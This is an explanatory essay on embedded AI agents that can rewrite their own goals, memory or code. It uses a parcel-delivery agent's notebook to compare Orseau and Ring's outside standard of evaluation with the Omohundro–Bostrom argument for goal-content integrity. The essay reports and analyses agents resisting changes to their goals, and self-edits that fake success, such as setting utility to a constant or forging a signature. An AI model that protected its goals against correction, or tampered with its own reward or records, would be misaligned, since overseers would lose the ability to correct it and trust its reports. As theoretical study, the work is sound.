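# Embedded agents that edit their own memory to change their effective objectives

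## What it means for an agent's memory to be part of its world

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, and its memory and program sit in physical storage, such as a robot's disk. The agent can therefore alter its own memory, on purpose or by accident, and so can a technician, a virus or a power surge. If the memory includes a statement of the agent's goal, altering it may change the goal the agent pursues. Researchers disagree about when that happens and whether a rational agent would ever cause it. Their disagreement grew out of an older model of agency in which an agent's goal cannot change in this way.

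### The standard model

In each cycle of the older model, the agent sends an action to its environment and the environment returns an observation. The *history* is the true sequence of actions and observations so far. A *policy* is the rule that turns the agent's situation into its next action. In this model the situation is the history, because the agent keeps a perfect record of it. Ordinary learning requires no change of policy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that a learning program responds differently as its experience grows, but follows one fixed rule from histories to actions throughout.

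The goal enters as a *utility function*, u, which gives each history a number between 0 and 1 saying how good it is. In reinforcement learning, the most familiar special case, that number is just the latest reward signal. Every cycle lengthens the history and so yields a new score, and the agent needs some way to add the scores up. The usual way is discounting: each later score counts for a fixed fraction γ (gamma) of the one before. The value of a history h under a given policy is then

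V(h) = E[ u(h₁) + γ·u(h₂) + γ²·u(h₃) + … ]

where h₁, h₂, h₃ are the histories one, two and three cycles further on, and E is the average over everything the agent thinks may happen, weighted by probability. An optimal policy is one that makes V as high as possible at every history.

With γ = 0.9, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a score ten cycles later counts for about a third of an immediate one. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define an effective horizon as the number of cycles after which all later scores together carry no more than a chosen small share of the total weight. For a share of one per cent, this is 44 cycles at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. A hard cut-off would be simpler, but the agent would ignore everything beyond it. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a button that subtracts 1 point when pressed,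 adds 10 points h steps later and subtracts 100 on the step after that. An agent that looks exactly h steps ahead never counts the penalty, so it keeps pressing. An edit the agent makes to itself now does its good or harm through later cycles, so γ also determines how much the agent's own future conduct matters to it.

The ideal agent of this kind is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. AIXI takes every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and drops those that its history contradicts. It then picks the action with the highest expected total future reward. No computer can run AIXI, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

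### Why a physical agent does not fit

AIXI's memory is safe by construction because nothing in the environment can read or change it. Hutter models the agent and environment as two machines that share one tape for actions and another for observations, but otherwise compute on "mutually inaccessible work tapes". In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call such an agent a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The agent assumes that it acts on the world from outside, much as a person plays a video game, and that no event in the world can overwrite its policy.

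*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Alexei never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game. Emmy is made of the same stuff as her surroundings and can modify herself, so she has to ask how to be sure she won't change her original goals in undesirable ways. AIXI cannot even represent this question. Genewein and colleagues observe that AIXI appears in none of the worlds it considers, because it is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable.

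How much this matters depends on the agent. In Muehlhauser's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau explains when the standard model is safe to use. He says the model works for a falling anvil, because the agent's sensors and limbs can count as part of the environment and the agent can foresee their destruction. It also works well enough as long as the brain or computer stays sealed. But once heat, drugs, ageing or a magnetic field can reach the part that does the calculating, the agent may not compute the way it assumes it will, so its plans may rest on a false premise. Orseau adds that source code is even easier to tamper with than a brain.

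An agent can also affect its environment by means other than its actions. In a game that Soares devised, a box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one with little computation or all ten with a very large computation, but a thermometer destroys every prize if the agent runs too hot. The outcome depends on the heat the agent's computation produces, which the standard model can't represent because it is neither an action nor an observation.

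Orseau and Mark Ring removed the separation between agent and environment in stages. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* lets the environment write the agent's memory but not its code. The agent then acts on its *memory state*, the current contents of its storage, which may differ from what actually happened. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) exposes the code as well. The environment can rewrite both the code and memory of its space-embedded agent, but a separate machine still does the agent's computing. Its space-time-embedded agent no longer has that separate machine. In both cases code and memory together make up the policy, and a change to either can change what the agent does.

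Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the most extreme version of this framework is a useful theory of intelligence, since it assumes so little. Orseau, in the interview with Muehlhauser, grants that the framework is general enough to cover even stones, but says that any difficulty in working with it comes from the real world. Newer models embed the agent for other purposes. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent, in order to measure the agent's capabilities relative to its world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend AIXI to agents that predict their own actions along with their observations, chiefly to explain how such agents can predict one another. The work of Orseau and Ring and of Everitt's group is still more directly relevant to the rewriting of stored goals.

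### A delivery agent and its notebook

Suppose that a depot runs a parcel-delivery agent whose entire storage is a notebook. The notebook holds three things:

- a goal line, which reads "Each hour, score the share of accepted parcels that have a signature from their address";
- a delivery log, which lists each accepted parcel with its sender's and recipient's addresses, and each signature as it comes in;
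- the code, a set of instructions for reading the goal line and the log, working out the value of each available plan and choosing the best.

The notebook travels in the van, where the agent, a customer or the rain can get at it.

One afternoon the log shows four parcels accepted and three signed for. The fourth, for 12 Mill Lane, is still in the van. For simplicity, assume that no more parcels are due today, any trip takes under an hour, scoring continues indefinitely, and γ is 0.9. Delivering the parcel brings a score of 1 in this hour and every later one, for a discounted total of 10. Parking or returning the parcel to its sender brings 0.75 an hour, for a discounted total of 7.5, so the agent drives to Mill Lane.

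Now someone, perhaps the agent, edits the notebook. Adding a true line to the log after each delivery is ordinary record-keeping, not the kind of edit that matters here.

**Edit A** replaces the delivery agent's goal line with "full marks always". It is based on a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, in which a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and types a command that sets its own utility function to a constant 1. After the edit, every plan is worth 10, so the delivery agent has no reason to deliver any parcel.

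**Edit B** rewrites the goal line in another notation: "Each hour, score 1 minus the share of accepted parcels that lack a signature from their address." The sums stay the same. If the new line used percentages, every value would be a hundred times larger, but the best plan would still be the trip to Mill Lane. This assumes that the code can read the new notation.

**Edit C** leaves the goal line unchanged but adds a false signature for the fourth parcel to the log. The agent counts four out of four and concludes that nothing is left to do. Deleting the entry that records the parcel's acceptance has the same effect, because the agent then counts three out of three. If "12 Mill Lane" were changed to "21 Mill Lane" instead, the agent would still try to deliver the parcel, but to the wrong address.

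**Edit D** changes only the code. The code used to look up "address" in the goal line from the recipient's column of the log, and now it uses the sender's column. Under this reading, none of the three earlier deliveries counts, but returning the fourth parcel to its sender would earn a quarter of full marks every hour. The agent therefore sets off to return the parcel.

The values that the agent computes after each edit are these:

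| Notebook | Deliver to 12 Mill Lane | Return to sender | Park | Goal line as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | original |
| Edit A | 10 | 10 | 10 | new meaning |
| Edit B | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 | new wording, same meaning |
| Edit C | 10 | 10 | 10 | untouched |
| Edit D | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | untouched |

Edits A, C and D each change what the agent works towards, but only A changes the plain-English meaning of the goal line. A letter-by-letter comparison of the goal line with a backup copy would catch A, raise a false alarm over B, and miss C and D.

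An agent that has undergone C will still deliver tomorrow's parcels, and it will drive to Mill Lane if someone restores the true log, whereas no correction of the log would move an agent that has undergone A. This gives some support to the view that C alters only what the agent believes and not what it wants. But restoring the log is itself another write to the notebook, and the agent has no other access to its past. Until someone makes the correction, the agent acts towards the fourth parcel as if it did not care about it. Orseau and Ring suggest that altering an agent's memory might be a particularly effective way of altering its behaviour, alongside giving it a goal in the first place.

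It also matters who makes the edit. If the agent makes edit A itself, rather than a customer, the edit is a choice, and we can ask whether it was rational. Everitt and colleagues consider only edits that the agent makes itself, while Orseau and Ring's models allow the environment to make them.

### Which edits change preferences?

Three things that the standard model treats as one are now separate. The *stored goal* is the part of the notebook that states what the agent should pursue, here the goal line. The *effective objective* is what the agent will actually work towards, given the goal line, the log and the code that reads them. The third is the depot manager's own utility function, which she applies to the true history to judge the agent. After edit C, the stored goal is intact, but the effective objective no longer includes the fourth parcel, and the manager scores the parked agent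 at 7.5 while the agent scores itself at 10. In the standard model, a single u could represent all three because the record was perfect and nothing could change the rule.

The judging function need not appear in the notebook. Orseau and Ring note that the utility function is part of the definition of an agent's value, and that the best agent by that definition may contain no representation of it. A notebook with no line stating the goal, only driving directions that happened to get every parcel to the right door, would fully satisfy the manager. Everitt and colleagues likewise measure an agent's performance by its initial utility function, even if the agent has since replaced it, and they assume that the initial function captures what the agent's designers want.

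An edit is a *preference change* if the agent ranks outcomes differently afterwards, and a *preference preservation* if the ranking stays the same even though the stored contents differ. A looks like a clear preference change and B a clear preservation. C and D are harder to place, because the answer depends on whether the agent's preferences are in the goal line, in its behavior, or in the standard by which someone judges it. A further question is whether a rational agent would make a preference-changing edit to itself, and there are four views on this.

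- On the view that follows from Orseau and Ring's model, the goal lies in the standard of evaluation, so that no edit to the notebook alters it, and an edit can only make the agent do better or worse by that standard.
- Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a rational agent will keep its goals, since they are more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues them; the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity.
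- Everitt and colleagues hold that it depends on how the agent scores its future: an agent leaves its goal in place if it foresees what an edit will do and judges the result by the utility function it has now, and otherwise it may not.
- Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals, so that giving one up is not in itself irrational.

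## The view that the goal lies in the standard of evaluation, not in the agent's memory

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring set out to measure the intelligence of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. They reach their final equation in stages, each giving the environment more control over the agent's code and memory. The utility function stays outside the agent throughout, so their model supports the view that no edit to an agent's storage can change its goal.

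### Legg's measure and Russell's

One ingredient is Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which goes back to *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A policy π scores the total reward it can expect, averaged over every computable environment whose rewards add up to no more than 1:

V(π, h) = Σ π(a | h) · Σ ξ(o | h, a) · [ r + V(π, hao) ]

Here h is the history so far. The first sum runs over all actions a, and π(a | h) is the probability that the policy picks a after that history. The second sum runs over all observations o, and ξ(o | h, a) is the probability that o comes next. The reward r is part of o, and hao is h followed by a and o. A policy's intelligence is its score when h is empty.

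Here ξ (xi) is the same kind of mixture of environments that AIXI uses. Each environment has weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI gets the highest score, but the measure ignores time and memory use, and Orseau and Ring point out that an agent built to maximise it would compute forever and never act.

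Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, from 1995, does account for them. The designer looks for the program that does best on a given computer. The program runs for a set time in each cycle, say a hundredth of a second, and if it has produced no action by then, the computer carries out a default one. A utility function u, which the designer chooses to suit the task, scores the whole history that results. The program's value is the average of these scores over the environments it might face.

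### An agent that writes its next policy

Orseau and Ring merge the two definitions and add self-modification. At time t the agent's policy πₜ produces both an action aₜ and the policy πₜ₊₁ that it will run in the next cycle:

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(aₜ, πₜ₊₁ | oₜ₋₁) · Σ ρ(oₜ | h, aₜ) · [ γₜ·u(haₜoₜ) + V(πₜ₊₁, haₜoₜ) ]

The symbol ρ (rho) replaces ξ and is the designer's best estimate of how the world behaves. Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of it as a universal mixture adjusted for everything people know about the actual world. The utility function u replaces the reward. The factor γₜ is the share of the total weight that falls on cycle t. Since the shares add up to 1, a discount of 0.9 would make them 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and a perfect run would be worth 1, whereas the delivery agent's was worth 10. The agent is also limited to a fixed number of computing steps per cycle and a fixed number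 of bits for its code and working memory combined.

The policy takes only the latest observation as input, so the agent can remember anything older only by writing it into the next policy. For the delivery agent, adding a true line to the log and replacing the goal line are therefore the same kind of act in the equation, since each gives the next cycle a different notebook. The best agent is the one whose actions and successive notebooks together produce the most utility.

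When V appears again on the right-hand side, πₜ₊₁ replaces πₜ, but u stays the same. It has no time index, and the agent's output contains no replacement for it.

### Putting code and memory in the environment

Up to this point, only the agent can change its own policy. Ring and Orseau had already studied an agent whose code the environment could read and write, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The space-embedded agent also keeps its memory in the environment.

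πₜ now produces only a proposal, consisting of an action a′ₜ and a next policy π′ₜ₊₁. The environment returns an observation o′ₜ and the actual next policy πₜ₊₁, which may differ from the proposed one. If the delivery agent writes a new page and the rain smears it, the van runs on the smeared page for the next hour. The equation has the same form as before, except that ρ now supplies πₜ₊₁.

The interaction protocol is then unnecessary, because an environment that can write anything into the agent's storage can put observations there and read the agent's actions from the same place. Orseau and Ring therefore rewrite the equation to contain only the policies that the agent proposes and the policies that the environment returns. They also set aside the limits on time and memory, because a separate machine with unlimited power still does the agent's computing and delivers the result immediately.

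It follows that no reward-seeking agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and gives it a reward of 0 in every cycle, while giving every other agent 1. It also follows that the agent can now predict changes to itself, such as its human owners installing more efficient code. AIXI cannot do this even in principle. Nor can the Gödel machine, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself when it finds a proof that the rewrite would help, unless it has a special protocol for receiving outside proposals.

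### Letting the environment do the computing

A real agent cannot have more computing power than the world around it provides. In the last stage Orseau and Ring remove the separate machine, and the environment runs the agent's code along with everything else. The agent's proposal is now one more thing that ρ generates, so the sum over proposals and the sum over replies merge into one:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [ γₜ·u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ) ]

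The sequence π₁…πₜ₋₁ contains every past state of the agent's storage. The sum runs over all the states πₜ that could come next, and ρ gives the probability of each. The expression in brackets is the discounted utility of the sequence up to and including πₜ, plus the value of everything that may follow it.

Actions and observations are no longer separate items, and there is no longer a limit on computing steps, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. Orseau and Ring still limit the length of the first program, π₁, because the best one might otherwise be infinitely long. They allow it at most a fixed number of bits, which they describe as the most that the programmers are ready to use. After the first cycle, the agent can grow or shrink. The best agent is the permitted π₁ with the highest value.

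In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau explains the same idea in plain words. Given a realistic environment and a block of memory on some computer or robot inside it, the problem is to find the best initial setting of the bits in that block, according to some measure of utility on the expected future.

### The agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the equation with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, as in John Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, and the cells around it may be in any state. The patch contains a particular pattern, the agent's "heart". The utility function gives 1 while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise.

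A glider from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial patch is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. To protect its heart, the patch may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the discount is 0.9, the heart is intact in the first cycle, and a bare heart has a one-in-ten chance of being destroyed in each later cycle. Its value is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.53. If a second patch surrounds its heart with a barrier that cuts the risk to one in a hundred, its value is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 0.92. A third patch has no barrier and uses its spare cells to write out the utility function in code. If nothing in the patch acts on that code, the patch's value is about 0.53, the same as the bare heart's.

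The second patch wins without containing any statement that hearts are worth keeping, so the best agent can lack the utility function that defines it as best.

Suppose a glider then knocks a hole in the barrier. The patch's prospects fall from 0.92 towards 0.53 because it is now a different policy with a different future, but the rule that an intact heart scores 1 does not change.

### What a rewritten goal line changes

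The delivery agent's goal line, like the barrier, is part of the policy, but the depot manager's function is not. Under this model, edit A (the switch to "full marks always") makes the agent worse at the goal it is judged by, rather than giving it a new one.

This is an inference from the form of Orseau and Ring's final equation, in which u scores the agent's states and no state can replace u. Orseau and Ring propose a measure of intelligence rather than a theory of preference, and they do not discuss whether an agent's goal survives an edit.

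If we accept this view, we group the four edits differently. Edit B (the new notation) doesn't change the agent's score under the manager's function. Edit C (the forged signature) and edit D (the changed code) each lower it from 10 to 7.5, since the agent parks after one and returns the parcel to its sender after the other. Edit A lowers it by the same 2.5 if the agent parks. A corrupted goal, a corrupted record and a corrupted reading of the goal are three ways of losing the same amount, and the model gives us no basis for calling one of them a change of mind and another a mistake.

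A preference change can even be an improvement. Suppose a clerk miscopied the goal line on the first day, so the agent has been collecting signatures from senders all along. A rewrite that corrected the error would change how the agent ranks its options and raise the agent's value.

There is a complication in what u gets to see. In the final equation, u scores the sequence of the agent's own states. If those states are just the notebook, then a skilled forgery and a real signature can produce the same sequence of notebooks, and u must give both the same score. The manager's standard would then be as easy to fool as the agent. Orseau and Ring leave room for a remedy, since they allow πₜ to take in the entire environment after the first cycle, including the doorstep at 12 Mill Lane. An outside standard therefore withstands edit C only if it also looks outside the notebook. (Whether the agent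 itself can detect such counterfeit memory is a separate matter.)

### Which part of the computation is the agent?

Widening πₜ in this way makes it harder to say what the agent is. The boundary between the agent and the environment may blur quickly once they start to interact. The heart can drift away from the cells where it began, and Orseau and Ring accept that after the start πₜ may be only a window onto whatever part of the world u takes into account. They leave open which part of the whole computation is the agent, with the initial program and the utility function among the candidates, and what it would mean for the agent to die. In Muehlhauser's interview, Orseau doubts that we could still identify an AI as a single entity if it copied itself and spread over many computers and robots.

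*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) claims more generally that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries, and that quantities such as its optimal policy can depend on which boundary we choose. If so, whether a given change counts as an edit to the agent or as an event in its surroundings may also depend on that choice.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) gives an exact condition for one kind of boundary. The condition applies to worlds like the Game of Life, which can carry out any computation and in which each cell's next state depends only on nearby cells. An agent in such a world is an automaton made of input cells, internal cells and output cells. The border of any patch of cells is the set of outside cells that can affect it within a given number of steps. If the border of the agent's internal cells consists of exactly its input cells, the agent is equivalent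 to a policy acting on a separate environment, much as in the standard model. A glider that strikes the internal cells without passing through the inputs breaks this condition, as does rain on the notebook. The edits that matter here are therefore the cases in which the boundary fails.

In the same paper, Lewandowski and colleagues also define *interactivity*, a standard of evaluation that works quite differently from the heart. Interactivity is the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's future behaviour from nothing, minus the length of the shortest program that generates it from the agent's past behaviour. It is high when the future behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. They prove that an agent's maximum interactivity depends on its capacity, which is limited by the size of its internal state. To make interactivity computable, they replace program length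 with the agent's own prediction errors, and they prove that if an agent seeking this version ever stops learning, it does worse than it could.

An agent that left its memory alone would fail by that standard, so a fixed standard can require an agent to rewrite its memory constantly. But the computable version of the standard lies partly inside the agent, because the agent's own predictor determines how complex a piece of behaviour counts as being. Editing the predictor can therefore change the score of the same behaviour. The claim that no edit can affect the standard holds for the heart and for the manager's function, but not for every function we might use to judge an agent.

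### Memory outside the notebook

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* that some of an agent's memory can be in its surroundings rather than its storage. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that another particular observation came earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page when they stop reading, and anyone who sees the folded page knows that it was unfolded before. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, we can delete at least one observation from that history and still predict the next observation just as well.

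In their experiments, simulated agents searched for a goal in a 13 by 13 grid and saw only the nine cells around them. The simplest agents computed the value of each move as a weighted sum of the pixels they saw, and the number of weights measured their internal memory. With no path on the ground, agents with fewer than 256 weights per move could not reach the goal. When the shortest path was visible, an agent with 16 weights per move earned more reward than an agent with 64 weights and no path. Agents also benefited from leaving trails that faded over time, even though they were not rewarded for making or following them. This benefit was statistically clear at only one memory size, 256 weights.

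In a talk on this work, Martin argues that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or the environment. If the agent manages with less, the environment must have supplied the rest. But the amount required may not be fixed. A visible path may simply make the task easier, in which case no capacity is missing. The fading trails are better evidence of memory than the ready-made paths, because the agent's own past movements produced the marks that later guided it.

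Suppose that the delivery agent chalks a cross on every door where it has a signature, and uses the crosses instead of the log. Someone who wipes off a cross can change what the agent does next without touching the log. Is that an edit to the agent's memory? *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) reviews a long philosophical dispute about a similar case. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything in a notebook he always carries, and argued that the notebook does for him what biological memory does for other people. Critics, chiefly Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, reply that being closely coupled to a mind does not make something part of it.

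The critics' point is stronger against the chalk than against the delivery agent's notebook, since the notebook is the agent's only storage. In Orseau and Ring's model, however, the score does not depend on whether the critics are right. The manager's function gives the same score for the same deliveries, wherever the marks that guided them were. Anyone who locates the goal in the agent's memory, by contrast, must first define the boundary of that memory.

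### Teleported and copied agents

An agent's survival over time is a separate problem from its boundaries in space. In *The Multi-slot Framework* (2014), Orseau describes worlds that hold several agents, each in its own slot, such as a computer or a robot body. In each cycle the environment may copy an agent to other slots or delete it, and the agents cannot see which slot they are in. It is therefore not obvious, as it is in the standard model, which future observations belong to an agent. An agent might count what happens in its present slot, to all its copies, to the first copy only, or to any agent with the same history, and each choice gives a different value function.

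The companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), uses formal thought experiments to compare two main types of agent. A *contentist* identifies itself with its information, so it cares about all its copies, while a *locationist* identifies itself with its hardware, so it cares about one slot.

In the first experiment, the agent can stay where it is for a reward R′ or have the environment move it to another slot for a reward R. A contentist that knows how the world works moves whenever R is larger than R′. A locationist stays if R′ is above zero, because it places no value on what happens in the other slot.

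In the second experiment the environment first makes a copy in the other slot. The copy receives R. The original receives nothing, and the environment deletes it one cycle later. The contentist gives each of the two a weight of one half, so a life of always accepting is worth

V = ½R + ½γV, which gives V = R/(2 − γ),

while a life of always refusing is worth R′/(1 − γ). The contentist accepts only if R exceeds R′ · (2 − γ)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the reward for copying has to be more than 11 times the reward for staying, and at 0.99 more than 101 times. The brief existence of one unlucky copy makes all the difference. AIXI, once it has enough experience of this world, just takes the option that pays more. Orseau explains that the history it plans from always belongs to a copy that survived, so it never expects to be the one that the environment deletes.

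Another result applies to a locationist that has to learn what kind of world it is in. If copying and staying yield the same reward, and someone forces the agent to follow a fixed routine for long enough, it will stick to that routine permanently. It believes that it has been in the right slot all along and that any departure from the routine might move it to the wrong one.

These agents can face the same world and rewards but differ in which future observations they count. Orseau concludes that "the agent's identity is defined by how it plans its future", and vice versa. This supports the idea that a rule of evaluation, not a particular set of bits, determines who the agent is. But in the 2014 papers, Orseau moves that rule into the agent, saying that the definition of its value function is generally written in its software, where it can be edited. If a technician changed a locationist's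 value function into a contentist's, the agent would start to accept teleportation, and on the 2014 account it would have acquired a different identity. On the 2012 account, the technician would only have changed the agent's policy, and the outside function would score the result by what the agent and its copies went on to do.

### Can an outside goal explain what the agent does?

The main objection to this view is that we normally expect a goal to help explain what its owner does, and a function that exists only in a judge's mind can't do that. If the delivery agent stays parked after edit A, it does so because of the new goal line in its notebook, not because of the manager's utility function.

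Standards of evaluation are also too easy to find. A stone scores very well if it is judged by how still it lies, but nobody would say that it is trying to keep still. Wyeth and Hutter worry that the framework assumes too little to be a theory of intelligence, and this worry applies equally to its use as a theory of goals. Orseau and Ring grant that, for AI with a narrow task, their framework may look like a step back from Russell's, because it hides the cycle of action and observation and makes it harder to reason explicitly about what the agent does.

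A defender of this view can point to the agent's origins. Orseau and Ring write that genuine choice belongs only to the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers. If the programmers picked π₁ because it scored well by u, then u helps explain the code they chose, including its original goal line. But u cannot explain what the agent does once a customer has replaced that line.

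The best reply comes from a later paper of Orseau's, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can explain a system either by its mechanism or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and turns this into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and compares the hypothesis that it is a *device*, best described by a rule from inputs to outputs, with the hypothesis that it is an *agent*, best described by a goal. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, which the observer updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Within each hypothesis, shorter descriptions can get more weight.

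A falling stone counts as a device, since Newton's laws predict its path more simply than a wish to reach the ground does. A thermostat is a borderline case. The policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo is purely reactive and can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a goal ascribed by an outside observer can be the simplest explanation of what a system does, even if it isn't written anywhere inside the system. A judge can score the stone that lies still by its stillness, but treating stillness as its goal predicts its behaviour no better than physics does.

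The firmness of such a verdict depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues note that if the observer ignores computing time, an agent can be described as a device with a description at most a fixed amount longer than its description as an agent. That amount is the length of a program that translates goals into behaviour. They suggest a prior that accounts for computing time, but the answer is still a subjective probability.

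The reply creates a problem for the view it defends. Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a small grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal for the agent to reach. Because people often change their minds halfway, the researchers let the observer assume that the goal could switch at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), which is 10 per cent at step 9 and 1 per cent at step 99. A system that switches occasionally therefore still counts as an agent, but one whose goal has changed.

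An observer who applied this method to the delivery agent would infer from its earlier trips that it was pursuing signatures. If the agent sat in the depot for days after edit A while unsigned parcels piled up, the observer would eventually conclude that it had stopped pursuing them. The function that explains the agent's behaviour would have changed along with the notebook. We can say the goal is unchanged only by going back to the manager's function, which does not explain why the van is parked.

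## The view that a rational agent keeps its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom treat a goal as something the agent itself has, which guides its actions and which an edit can change. They argue that an agent that can foresee the effects of such an edit will normally prevent it.

### The argument for goal-content integrity

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that self-improvement will lead almost all AI systems to protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he points out that a self-edit affects everything an agent does afterwards. An edit that makes the agent's algorithms more efficient improves its performance for the rest of its existence, but one that subtly changes its goals may make it behave badly, by its present standards, for just as long. His example is a book-loving agent that acquires the goal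 of burning books, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. An agent that foresees such changes will study itself before it edits anything, and will write out its goals explicitly so that later versions can keep serving them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, limits the argument to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. For the delivery agent, collecting signatures is a final goal and driving to 12 Mill Lane is only a means to it. If the recipient moves house, the agent should drop the trip without regret. With that restriction, the argument runs as follows:

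1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. How far the goal is achieved depends partly on what the agent does later.
3. The agent is more likely to work for the goal later if it still has the goal then.
4. The agent judges an edit by the goals it has now.

It follows that the agent has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goals.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that the agent judges by its present goals. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody at 12 Mill Lane will ever sign. Trying to deliver then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7.5, or 9.75. Edit A, the switch to "full marks always", would leave the agent parked with three signatures out of four. That outcome scores 7.5 under the present goal line, so the agent rejects the edit. The same outcome would score 10 under the new goal line, so an agent that judged the edit by the new line would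 accept it, even with the same predictions about the parcel. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues treat self-modification as harmless only if the agent uses its current utility function.

Omohundro and Bostrom give little separate defence of this premise, which they take to follow from what pursuing a goal is. An agent picks the actions that best serve its goals, and it chooses whether to edit itself in the same way. Omohundro writes that the way to maximise your utility is to maximise that utility and "not some other utility".

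The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. Omohundro calls goal protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a psychological pull. He observes that people have good reason to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. In his version, the agent has an instrumental reason to keep its goals, which other reasons can outweigh. Southan, Ward and Semler go further and deny that giving up a goal is irrational.

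### Which goals does an inconsistent agent protect?

Omohundro assumes that the agent will have a utility function to protect, and supports this with an argument about exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It can drive in circles forever, using fuel on each leg without ending up anywhere it likes better than where it started. Other agents can profit from such a cycle. A self-improving agent will look for all such weaknesses, including those nobody has exploited yet, and remove them unless doing so takes too many resources. Omohundro expects it to end up with preferences that a utility function can represent.

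Bostrom is less sure that agents face pressure to be consistent. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of making them consistent. His argument for goal-content integrity doesn't depend on the agent having a utility function, since it applies to any final goal the agent can serve later.

The traveller prefers Chicago to Memphis, Memphis to New York, and New York to Chicago, so it has to reverse or drop at least one of these preferences to remove the cycle. The cycle doesn't determine which one. If the traveller gives up preferring Chicago to Memphis, it will settle in Memphis, but if it gives up preferring Memphis to New York, it will settle in New York. Omohundro's agent may therefore have to change its preferences before it has a consistent set to preserve. The argument for preservation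 is clearest for an agent whose goals are already consistent.

### Goals, copies and survival

Bostrom considers goal-content integrity in a sense more fundamental than survival. A software agent can move between machines and duplicate itself exactly, so losing one copy may not matter to it. If the depot has copied the notebook into a second van, the delivery agent has little reason to mind if the first van burns, but good reason to mind if the clerk miscopied the goal line. Bostrom suggests that where agents swap memories and skills, it might be best to tell them apart by their final values rather than by their bodies or memories.

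Humans seem to do the opposite, holding on to life but often letting their values drift. Bostrom explains that survival is usually one of our final goals, and suggests that our values may often drift because we don't know precisely what they are. Revising a belief about what one values is different from changing the value, but people sometimes knowingly change the value too. For example, someone may decide to have a child expecting to love the child for its own sake later, even if they don't particularly like children now.

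### When present goals favour a change

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow that an agent may sometimes change its final goals. Omohundro attributes his exceptions to the utility function being physically stored, which lets it have effects besides guiding the agent. It takes up space, other agents may read it, and the agent's goal may refer to the stored function itself.

Omohundro's example of self-reference is a utility function that counts how long the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero. The agent scores best by overwriting the stored function with zero. Omohundro calls this a very obscure case and says nobody would want to build such an agent. Bostrom gives an example closer to ordinary life, in which an agent might have the final goal of becoming the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. If it lacks compassion, that goal gives it a reason to acquire some.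 Bostrom thinks that a future parent may have a final goal of this kind, or may instead value the experiences and social role of parenthood and undergo the change in goals that comes with them.

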